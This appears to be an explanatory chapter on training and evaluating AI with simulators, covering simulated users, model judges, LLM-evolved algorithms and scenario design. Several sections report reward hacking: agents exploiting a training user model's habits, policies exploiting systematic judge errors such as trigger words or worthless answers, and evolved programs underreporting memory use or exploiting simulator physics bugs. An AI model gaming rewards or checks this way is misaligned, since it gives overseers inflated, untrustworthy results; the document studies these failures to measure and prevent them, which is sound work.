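The model that plays the user gets a role and a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for a larger size if the exchange is free. It writes an opening message, and the agent answers or looks something up in the shop's database. The two alternate until the user model writes an end marker or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

The user model builds each message from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every step it assigns a probability $p_i$ to each possible next token, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, $T$, changes the probabilities before the draw:

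$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the user model's token probabilities are unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely token. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the first rises to 99.4% at $T = 0.1$. If a reply involves 20 such choices, the user model gives its most likely reply about 88% of the time at $T = 0.1$ and about once in a million times at $T = 1$.

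A low-temperature user therefore reacts in nearly the same way whenever the agent writes the same thing, much like an Atari game without sticky actions. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe role-playing models in general as nearly deterministic because their messages are so predictable. Raising the temperature makes less likely replies more common, but it doesn't add new kinds of customers. If a user model rarely loses patience at $T = 1$, the agent gets little practice with impatient customers.

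### The same agent trained at two temperatures

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generate customer-service tasks, each with a database, a set of business rules and a target state for the database. The agent earns reward for bringing the database closer to the target and loses reward for breaking a rule. The user model doesn't assign reward, so the agent can't gain by flattering it, only by getting more useful information from it.

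To study what they call user-simulator hacking, they trained the language model Qwen-32B on some of these tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, once at temperature 0.1 and once at 1.0. They tested both agents during training on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in one test and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the other.

The agent trained with the low-temperature user earned more reward in training, and sooner. Its scores stayed high throughout with DeepSeek as the test user, but with GPT-4.1 its retail score peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the temperature-1.0 user kept a stable or rising score with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

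At each point in training, both tests used the same agent weights. A general breakdown would have lowered both scores, so the drop in the score with GPT-4.1 reflects the change of user. Neither the training reward nor a test with the training user would have shown this drop.

The higher training reward at temperature 0.1 is weaker evidence of overfitting, because a predictable user makes learning easier even without it, just as fixed random numbers do in PEGASUS. Zeng and colleagues interpret the higher reward as a sign that the agent exploited DeepSeek's habits, for example by phrasing questions to draw out extra hints. They infer this from the scores and don't identify the phrases that caused it.

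The experiment also compares only one agent per temperature, and results vary a lot between training runs of this kind. In *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 percentage points on another customer-service benchmark. In an exploratory part of that study, agents trained with a smaller or a larger user model did better with the user model they had trained with after four passes through the training data, but the order had reversed after eight. The LOGIGEN result shows that this kind of overfitting can happen, but not how common it is or what temperature would prevent it.

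LOGIGEN's main training runs used DeepSeek at temperature 1.0 and raised the larger agent's success rate on τ²-bench from 62.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek also played the customer in that test, so the gain is weak evidence of how the agent would do with other users.

### Nine unfamiliar user models

If we count the user model as part of the scenario, the drop in an agent's performance when the simulated user changes from DeepSeek to GPT-4.1 belongs to the narrow-scenarios term of the identity in the first section. Testing with more user models measures this drop better. A behavior that all language models share but customers don't is a simulator quirk, and only tests with people can reveal it.

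In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier language models are to serve than people. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of tasks with real users on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. When three leading commercial models played the user, it completed 82.4% to 84.4%. Such models are unusually cooperative as users because they are trained to be helpful and explicit.

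MIMESIS is a 9-billion-parameter model trained specifically to play users. It first learned to predict what people wrote next in real conversations, then learned from people's accounts of why they had written each message. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for well-timed use of 13 realistic behaviours, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify a request.

Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, using the same algorithm. They tested both in eight environments with nine user models that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for the other, and scored higher with all nine user models, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. A further training method, which turns the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes for the agent, raised the average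 to 31.1.

The same trained agents produced all nine wins, so the wins are not independent confirmations, but they do make it unlikely that the advantage depends on one test user's habits. Even with GPT-5.6, which is closely related to its training user, the GPT-5.5-trained agent scored 26.9, against 31.1 for the agent trained with MIMESIS. All nine test users were language models, however, so the comparison can't show how either agent would do with people.

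### Trained assistants meet real people

Tests of this kind with people are rare, and some are very small. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that the human study for UserRL, an earlier framework for training with simulated users, had only five participants. The study by Suh and colleagues was much larger, with 283 participants.

They trained copies of one small assistant and changed only the simulated user. Three of the user models role-played from written instructions. The fourth was the same underlying model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two model judges scored each training conversation.

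The human participants worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real requests where model judges check each answer against a list of requirements. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are judge scores out of 100, and the last two are the percentage of comparisons the assistant won against its untrained version.

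| User in training | Score with basic role-player | Score with unfamiliar fine-tuned user | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 68.5 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-player, real opening messages | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9 | not tested |
| Role-player, random personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 58.1 |

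Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people had no detectable preference for the trained assistant. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small benefit is still possible. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored almost the same with the basic role-player, 88.7 against 88.5, so a developer who tested only with the role-player could not have distinguished the two assistants. People preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user in 57.3% of direct comparisons.

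The unfamiliar fine-tuned user, which was trained on a different set of WildChat conversations, did distinguish between them. Testing with a user model trained on human messages may therefore be a cheap substitute for some human studies. The evidence comes from three comparisons on writing tasks, using an assistant with only 3 billion parameters. On WildBench, the advantage of training with the fine-tuned user was largest for creative writing and not statistically significant for mathematics and programming, where success depends less on how the assistant handles the conversation.

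*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from realistic users. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of WildBench requirements. Training raised this to 39.8% with a role-player, 40.6% with a fine-tuned user and 41.1% with a fine-tuned user that also generated private thoughts, so training with the role-player was enough to produce almost all the improvement. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding figures were 51.1% without training, 53.6% with the basic role-player and 61.5% with the fine-tuned user.

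One possible reason is that every training conversation in Naous and colleagues' experiment opened with a real person's message, even when a role-player wrote the rest. Real openings helped in Suh and colleagues' experiment too, but closed less than half of the gap. The studies also used different assistants, user models and judges, and Naous and colleagues did not test their assistants with people.

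### Does variety or realism matter more?

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a bound for conversations that resembles the first section's simulation lemma. Over $H$ turns, an agent's returns with the simulated and the real user differ by at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per turn and $\delta_i$ measures how much the two users' replies differ in distribution at turn $i$. Early differences count more because they affect every later turn. If $\delta_i$ is the same at every turn, the sum is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten.

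Variety affects this bound only through $\delta$, which is large if the user model is too predictable or if it is erratic in ways people aren't. More variety therefore lowers the bound only if it makes the simulated user more like real ones, much as random friction values help a robot only if they prepare it for the real floor.

Their experiment is evidence that the choice of user model matters. In a document-editing task, training with an ordinary role-player, which tends to accept bad edits or give away the answer, lowered the agent's score from 32.2 to 26.1 on a measure of overlap with the intended text. Training with a fine-tuned user model raised the score to 34.6. In a mathematics task, both users helped, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3% with the ordinary role-player and 91.5% with the fine-tuned model. The experiment does not show that human realism matters, because the conversations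 used for fine-tuning came from a larger language model playing the user.

Bao and colleagues tested a kind of variety that doesn't depend on the user model's habits. They deleted each sentence of the user's replies with a fixed probability before the agent saw it, and the user model didn't know which sentences were missing. An agent trained on complete replies succeeded on 53.9% of τ²-bench retail tasks when it could read everything and 41.2% when 40% of sentences were deleted. An agent trained with 40% of sentences deleted scored 47.1% and 39.2%, so it was no better even under the conditions it had trained for. Training with randomly mixed or gradually increasing deletion rates also didn't improve results by more than the variation between runs.

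This result is compatible with LOGIGEN's because a higher temperature makes a user's phrasing less predictable but leaves the agent with the information it needs, whereas deleting sentences removes some of that information. Bao and colleagues also found that training with missing sentences became useful on their second benchmark under a different learning method, in which the agent had to write down what it still needed to know and the algorithm compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same point.

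Current evidence suggests that realism matters more than variety for how well an assistant serves people. Giving Suh and colleagues' role-player random personas made it more varied and improved the assistant, but fine-tuning the simulated user on human messages improved the assistant more. A larger fine-tuned user brought a significant gain, but a larger and more capable role-player did not. However, real people differ from one another, so a model fine-tuned on their messages is probably also more varied, and none of these studies separates realism from variety. One way to separate them would be to train four assistants, using a role-player and a fine-tuned user each at a low and a high temperature, and have people compare the assistants.

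### Judges that make the same mistakes every time

LOGIGEN can check a database, but no simple program can decide whether a blog post is good, so a model judge with fixed weights and instructions scores it instead. The judge tends to make the same kinds of mistake throughout training, which matters if the policy can influence when those mistakes occur.

Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the answer looks like. If $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

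$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The policy still does best by answering correctly, although it learns more slowly. But if the judge always accepts wrong answers written in a certain style, those answers earn the full reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, points out that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. A systematic error is a simulator quirk in the first section's terms, and new questions marked by the same judge will not expose it.

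In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added artificial errors to a perfect grader for arithmetic problems and used it to train two language models. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers written in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were nearly right, accuracy plateaued at a lower level. By about step 50, almost every attempt earned full reward, so the reward no longer distinguished good attempts from bad ones. In other runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. With one word, the models mostly kept their sound reasoning and added the word. With another, they adopted a style of answering that replaced the calculation, and accuracy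 fell almost to zero. The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

Using the simulated user as the judge may add to the risk, because a single quirk in the user model can then affect both the conversation and its score. Naous and colleagues trained some assistants on the simulated user's ratings, which cut computation by more than half and gave results as good as those from a separate judge. But the user models' ratings correlated at only about 0.4 with real users' ratings.

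### Predicting which mistake training will find

A judge may have many weaknesses that a particular policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 known types of worthless answer to mathematics problems, some of which model judges accept as correct. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each type, $\hat p$, and how often the judge accepted it, $a$. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded answers of that type is

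$$256\,\hat p\,a.$$

They call this the type's exposure. Suppose the judge accepts one type 90% of the time, and the policy produces that type in 0.3% of answers. The judge accepts a second type 60% of the time, and the policy produces it in 4% of answers. Their exposures are about 0.7 and 6.1, so the policy should exploit the second type first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

The policy was a small language model that produced such answers on its own only 19 times in 174,760. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on a mixture of correct and worthless answers, with a different share of each type. They then ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and each time the first type to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that type in six of the 12, and the policy's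 initial tendency alone in two. No type with an exposure below 1.9 took hold within the 300 training steps.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted how well it resisted exploitation. Of two related judges, the more accurate one accepted some worthless answers far more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

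Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. As in the kernel-writing experiments, a rewarded answer gets more reinforcement when most other attempts at the same problem fail. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on a hard problem as on an easy one.

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected one type of worthless answer, but this did little to stop the policy from exploiting the judge. When they blocked the type that the judge accepted most often, the policy exploited the same type as before. Blocking the type it had exploited led it to another 10 or 20 steps later. In three of the four runs, exposure predicted which type the policy exploited after the block.

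The prediction covers only the first exploit. In several runs, a type of exploit that the judge accepted more readily later displaced the first. The method also needs a list of suspicious answers to measure, and a larger policy may find types that are not on the list. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the data observed during training are generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the judge accepts. The paper's remedy is to independently check whether some answers are correct during training and use the results to correct the reward.

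## Algorithms evolved by language models against system simulators

A language model can also produce better and better programs without any change to its weights. It writes a program, a simulator scores it, and the best programs go into the prompt for the next attempt. Engineers use this method to find scheduling, routing and caching rules for computer systems, where a simulator can score each attempt with little compute. According to InfoQ (2026), any Google Cloud customer can now run one such tool, AlphaEvolve, on their own code.

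### From prompt to program and back

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied three open-source versions of the method, OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, to ten problems in computer systems. All three repeat the same steps:

1. Build a prompt from the problem description and some earlier programs.
2. Have a language model write a new program or edit an old one.
3. Run the program on a predefined set of workloads, usually in a simulator, and compute a score.
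4. Store the program with its score and any feedback, and choose which stored programs go into the next prompt.

Evolving algorithms with a language model is a search over programs, not reinforcement learning, because the model's weights stay fixed. In the first section's terms, the evolved program is the policy and each workload is a scenario. The optimisation bias is still present, because the proof in that section requires only that the search selects the program with the highest training score, however the candidates were generated.

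*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this bias. In its experiments, small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving word problems, so the results may not carry over exactly to systems programs. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In a separate test with 16 questions, GEPA's own scores overstated its progress by up to 26 points.

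The bias is so large partly because most changes do harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced. If a change lowers the true score by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, it appears to gain 2.6 points on average, and the loop keeps it.

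### Running a job on cheap cloud machines

In one of Cheng and colleagues' problems, a policy has to finish a job by a deadline. It can use "spot instances", spare machines that cloud companies rent out for 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can take back at any time. At each moment, the policy can run the job on a spot instance if one is available, run it on an ordinary machine at full price, or wait. Moving to a new machine takes set-up time. Each scenario combines a trace of when spot instances were available with settings such as the job's length and the set-up time.

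The best human-designed rule, Uniform Progress, compares the work done with a steady pace towards the deadline. A 40-hour job due in 50 hours should have completed 16 hours of work after 20 hours. If the job is behind, the rule pays full price whenever no spot instance is available. If it is ahead, the rule normally uses only spot instances. Its weakness is that it takes every spot instance, including those that disappear before the job has made much progress.

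Cheng and colleagues ran each search for 100 rounds, starting from a simpler greedy policy. To reduce overfitting, they scored candidates on 30% of the traces and reported final results on the full set. GEPA with Google's Gemini 3 produced the best program. This program tracks how long spot instances have tended to last, waits longer when availability is high and improving, and stays on ordinary machines when the deadline is close. It met every deadline and lowered costs by an average of 6% compared with Uniform Progress, and by up to 35% on individual traces. The search took about five hours and cost less than $30.

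Earlier candidates judged stability by the longest stretch of availability so far. Later ones used percentiles, which a single unusual stretch hardly affects. The final program also computes these values from the trace it is running on instead of relying on fixed thresholds, so it can adapt to a new trace.

The other searches did worse. The table shows the average cost over three runs; Uniform Progress scored 101.7.

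| Search method | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 112.7 | 107.4 |
| GEPA | 99.1 | 95.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 107.2 | 105.0 |

Four of the six combinations cost more than the human rule. Reporting the best of six adds some optimisation bias, but the winning combination's standard deviation between runs was only 0.5, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain a lead of six points. Many studies do fewer than three runs, and *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) points out that researchers often rank such methods after a single run of each.

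### Few traces and narrow traces

Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring candidates on diverse traces. They report that using a single availability pattern made the evolved policy worse on unseen workloads and that diverse traces reduced the problem, but they don't say how large the loss was. The appendix they cite for this result describes a different comparison. They set aside 30% of the data for training, then compared an OpenEvolve search that used all of those traces with one that used only 3% of them, or about 1% of all the data. The savings curves had similar shapes in both cases, and the evolved policy, Uniform Progress and the greedy policy ranked in the same order.

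The two results can both be true, because a small sample of traces may still contain several availability patterns, while more recordings of a single pattern add no new ones. But the curves could look similar even if there were a loss of a few per cent, which is about as much as the best evolved policy gained over Uniform Progress. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many traces a search needs, and it doesn't measure the benefit of diversity.

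ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems unrelated to the Atari environment with the same initials, provides clearer evidence of overfitting. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that two of four search methods overfitted on at least 30% of these problems, and recommends rescoring the final programs on private tests.

Other evolved programs have generalised well. Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, evolved a radio receiver on one simulated model of how signals travel. On two models that the search had not used, the receiver performed about as well as a neural network built for the same job. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) also reports better generalisation than classical theory predicts for programs with so many input features. It conjectures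 that the language model's prior knowledge steers the search away from programs that only fit the data.

A search can also add scenarios as it runs. *RAISE* (2026) keeps looking for problem instances on which the current programs do badly and adds them to the scoring set. It scores each program by its average over this set because the worst score depended too much on single odd instances.

### How much feedback the language model gets

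In most of the earlier cases, the scenarios influenced the policy only through what it observed and a numerical reward. A language model can also read a report about each scenario. Cheng and colleagues tested three levels of detail on the spot-instance problem:

| Feedback after each attempt | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Full breakdown for every trace | 10.2% |

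They conclude that too much detail can lead to overfitting. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because a long report might also distract the model. Separate scores for the search traces and unseen traces would help to distinguish these explanations, since overfitting widens the gap between the scores. The difference between 13.0% and 10.2% may also be due to chance, since standard deviations between runs in the main experiment on this problem ranged from 0.5 to 5 on costs of about 100.

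The counting argument from the PEGASUS section shows how feedback could cause overfitting. Suppose a search writes 100 programs whose returns lie between 0 and 1, and we want all 100 scores to be within 0.05 of the true values with 95% probability. If the language model gets no feedback, its programs don't depend on the scenarios, so $K = 100$ and the formula requires 1,659 scenarios.

With feedback, each program depends on the results of earlier ones, so $K$ has to include every program that the search could have written. If each attempt can produce $m$ different reports, then for any fixed sequence of the model's own random choices,

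$$K \le 1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^{99}.$$

If the report is only "better" or "worse", $m = 2$ and the search requires about 14,600 scenarios. With a three-digit score, $m = 1{,}000$ and it requires about 137,500. Reporting a three-digit score for each of 100 traces would multiply that by roughly another hundred. These are worst-case figures, and a real search needs far fewer scenarios because a language model doesn't use every digit to memorise the scenarios. But they show why a more detailed report gives the search more opportunity to fit particular traces.

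Some kinds of detailed feedback carry less risk of overfitting. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends returning error logs along with the scores. A syntax error message helps the model repair its program and contains no information about the traces.

### Should the same program always get the same score?

Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to make scoring smooth and deterministic. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* likewise recommends that the same candidate always get the same score, if necessary by replaying fixed, seeded scenarios. It also recommends checking the winners on held-out data when the target is the quality of a model or data pipeline.

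The argument for determinism is that noise can mislead the search. In one of Cheng and colleagues' problems, programs control congestion in a simulated network where data flows start at random times within a 10-millisecond window. GEPA fully evaluates a new program only if the program first does better on a small batch of tests, and on this problem GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. With GPT-5, all three GEPA runs ended at the baseline's score of 69, while OpenEvolve, which keeps a varied population of programs, averaged 92 with the same model.

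Cheng and colleagues blame the noise for these rejections, but bad proposals may account for many of them. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 61% to 96% of rewrites after the first round were really no better than the current version. Running GEPA with fixed start times would have shown how much of the rejection rate came from noise.

Noise can also let bad programs through. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) re-evaluated its evolved code-writing pipelines by averaging five runs instead of using one, and their scores fell by 5–7%. It recommends averaging three to five runs or making the evaluation deterministic. Some noise comes only from the hardware. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), later candidates ran on busier machines, which lowered their time-sensitive scores. There is no reason to keep this noise, which is unrelated to program quality.

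Random traffic or spot availability is different, because the program will face such variation in use. We can write the score of a program $\pi$ as

$$\text{score} = R_P(\pi) + L(\pi) + \text{measurement noise},$$

where $L(\pi)$ is the program's luck on the scenarios in the test. Suppose luck and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging 25 repeats on the same scenarios reduces the standard deviation of the total error from 7.1 to 5.1, because the luck is the same every time. Averaging 25 runs with a fresh set of scenarios each time reduces it to 1.4. A fully deterministic score can therefore look exact and still be off by several points.

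Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends fixed seeds as a defence against programs that exploit the evaluator. Fixed seeds make an exploit reproducible and stop a program from winning by drawing an easy scenario, but they also allow the search to overfit to those seeds. The guide also recommends validating winners on held-out data, which would catch this overfitting.

The search could also use the compromise from the PEGASUS section, shared draws that change between rounds, but it would have to rescore the current best program on each new set. Hu and Tang redrew the questions every round in one setting, with three runs, and it didn't raise the final gain on held-out questions.

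They suggest that fixed questions may do less damage than expected because a version that got lucky on them is hard to beat on those same questions, which blocks many harmful changes along with some good ones. The reported score can then be badly inflated even though the program hasn't become worse. Larger question sets reduced this inflation but raised held-out gains in only one of the two tasks in the main comparison.

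On this evidence, deterministic scoring during the search is reasonable if it covers many scenarios and the published result comes from new ones. The final check also has to be large enough to estimate the gain precisely. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

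Aït Aoudia and colleagues suggest a separate validation tool that would detect when a program starts to overfit, so that the search stops refining it. Evaluating the final result would then require a third set of scenarios, since the validation scenarios would have influenced the search.

### Exploiting a flaw in the simulator

Testing on held-out scenarios can't reveal an error that is the same in all of them. *Vulcan* (2025) evolved rules for managing a cache, a small, fast memory that holds data a program is likely to need again. The simulator relied on each rule to report how much extra memory it used. All fifty rules underreported it, so part of their 3–5.1% improvement over a simple first-in, first-out rule came from exceeding the memory limit.

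In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model wrote programs that arranged solar panels in a three-dimensional structure on a flat roof. The simulator divided each panel into small cells and, every six minutes of a single day, traced a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun to check whether another panel blocked it. The score was the energy collected over that day.

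The first winning designs were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some panels floated in mid-air. The researchers used a coding agent to add a check that every panel was connected to the ground. The next winners contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator's numerical checks missed a panel that was extremely close to another, so light passed through it. Several panels could therefore collect the same sunlight, although real ones would have shaded each other.

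Testing on more dates or cities wouldn't have exposed this error, but a separate ray tracer with different numerical checks might have. Brenner and colleagues instead had the coding agent and a human expert inspect the winning designs, corrected the scoring or the simulated physics, and ran the search again. After these corrections, the best design with the same panel area as an existing human-designed open cube collected 2.9% more energy than the cube.

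The corrections didn't change the scenario, which Brenner and colleagues limited to June 21 in Boston to keep the demonstration simple. One of the final designs has partitions tilted exactly 19 degrees to the south, which is the angle between the noon sun and the vertical on that date. In late December, that angle is about 66 degrees. Simulating a whole year would show how well the design performs in winter.

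### Can language models tell when a simulation error matters?

A simulator flaw can leave the ranking of designs unchanged, for example by making every design look 10% faster. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise the flaws that change the ranking.

The task was to choose among four designs for a system that runs language models for many users. Hwang and colleagues altered one calculation in a simulator of such systems. In one version, for example, data transfers no longer competed for a shared network connection. They then looked for two workloads for which the altered simulator recommended the same design, but the original simulator recommended it for only one. A model that always accepts or always rejects the altered simulator's recommendation can't get both workloads right.

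Thirteen models each attempted 29 such pairs three times. They could read the altered simulator's code and results, but nobody told them what had changed. After choosing a design, each model could review its answer. The table shows final accuracy for seven of them.

| Model | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% |
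| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% |

With the original simulator, 12 of the 13 models chose correctly at least 97% of the time, so a test with an accurate simulator would have missed most of these differences.

About a quarter of the answers that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Of these 319 answers, 190 kept a wrong recommendation, 102 abandoned a right one, and 27 replaced a wrong recommendation with another wrong design.

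When told to check the simulator's code against the system's specification, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the flaw in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112 without the instruction. It rejected more wrong recommendations (59 of 87, up from 34) but accepted fewer right ones (60 of 87, down from 76). The instruction may have suggested that something was wrong.

Hwang and colleagues treat the original simulator's output as correct, although the simulator is only a model of the real hardware. They also test one flaw at a time on four fixed designs. An evolutionary search generates many more designs and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which may favour designs that benefit from a flaw. A human engineer would be unlikely to shortlist the solar slivers, for example. Hwang and colleagues propose testing whether a language model's review improves the results of such a search.

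## Designing the scenarios for a training reward

Suppose a company trains a policy to schedule jobs in a small data centre. A simulator generates the jobs and the machine failures, and the reward depends on how many jobs finish on time. The designers decide to vary four features:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Load | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 95% of capacity |
| Job mix | Mostly short, mostly long, mixed, a few very large |
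| Failures | None, one machine, several machines, a whole rack, slow machines, network outage |
| Arrivals | Steady, daily peak, sudden bursts |

The environment seed determines everything else, such as the length of each job and the minute a machine fails. This invented example has $5 \times 4 \times 6 \times 3 = 360$ combinations, not counting seeds.

### Which combinations to include

If simulation takes little compute, the designers can include all 360 combinations with many seeds for each. If every scenario takes hours to run or needs real machines, they need a smaller set. A common compromise is pairwise coverage, which includes every pair of values in at least one scenario. Five loads and six failure patterns make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them, so the set needs at least 30 scenarios.

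Thirty scenarios are also enough here to include all 119 pairs of values. Each combination of load $l$ and failure pattern $f$ gets job mix $(f+l) \bmod 4$ and arrival pattern $(f-l) \bmod 3$, where the values of each feature are numbered from 0 in the order of the table and "mod" gives the remainder after division. Thirty combinations drawn at random would contain only about 64% of the load–failure pairs, and getting all of them would take about 120 random draws on average.

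Pairwise coverage can miss problems that occur only when three values combine. The 30 scenarios contain 120 of the 342 possible triples. A rack failure at 95% load appears only with a few very large jobs, so the scenarios can't reveal a policy that handles this combination but fails when most jobs are long. Covering every triple would take at least $5 \times 6 \times 4 = 120$ scenarios.

Coverage also doesn't ensure that scenarios appear in realistic proportions. Five of the 30 scenarios have no failures, but failure-free days might make up 95% of real days. And with one seed per combination, a large network could memorise all 30 scenarios, as the CoinRun policies did with 100 levels.

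### When to draw new seeds

The designers must also decide how often the seeds change. The table compares three schedules over a million training episodes.

| Schedule | Different scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of 500 | 500 | 2,000 | The policy can memorise them |
| Fresh draw for every episode | 1,000,000 | 1 | Comparisons are noisy |
| Shared by a group of 16, then renewed | 62,500 | 16 | Less variety in each update |

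The third schedule uses common random numbers, explained in the PEGASUS section, only within each group of sixteen attempts. All sixteen start from the same seed, and the learning algorithm compares each return with the group's average. It updates the policy only after the group has finished, and doesn't use that seed again.

Grouping episodes by scenario is good for comparing attempts but poor for estimating the average return. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10, and the scenario accounts for 90% of the variance. With 1,024 episodes on separate scenarios, the average has a standard error of 0.31. With 64 groups of 16, the standard error is 1.19, because episodes in a group share a scenario and therefore tend to have similar returns. The designers could therefore train with groups and track progress with separate, ungrouped episodes.

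Changing the listed features is not enough if the seed stays fixed. POET, a method that evolves terrains and walking policies together, varied settings such as the width of pits but kept the terrain generator's seed fixed. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that each combination of settings therefore produced only one terrain, and a policy that solved it might fail on another terrain with the same settings.

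### Events that rarely occur

Suppose a rack fails on 1% of real days, and the designers draw scenarios with that frequency. The probability that $n$ draws contain no rack failure is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 draws. For a 95% chance of at least one, they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 draws. One example is not much to learn from, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 1,570 draws. If a fixed set happens to contain no rack failure, the policy will never practise one, however long it trains.

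The designers can instead generate rack failures in 20% of scenarios and correct the average with weights. Each weight is the real frequency divided by the training frequency:

$$w_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0.01}{0.20} = 0.05, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{0.99}{0.80} = 1.2375.$$

If the policy scores 20 on days with a rack failure and 90 on other days, its real average is 89.3. The unweighted average in training is 76, but the weighted one is $0.2 \times 0.05 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 1.2375 \times 90 = 89.3$. The correction slightly reduces precision on ordinary days. If returns vary equally on both kinds of day, 1,000 weighted scenarios estimate the overall average about as well as 816 scenarios drawn at their real frequencies. But the weighted set contains about 200 rack failures, while 1,000 scenarios drawn at their real frequencies would contain about 10.

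Weights also keep the policy from learning the wrong odds. Suppose a warning light comes on before 90% of rack failures and on 5% of other days. In reality, only 15% of warnings precede a rack failure, but 82% do in the unweighted training scenarios, so a policy trained on those scenarios could learn to clear the rack at every warning. Weighting the returns during training restores the 15% rate.

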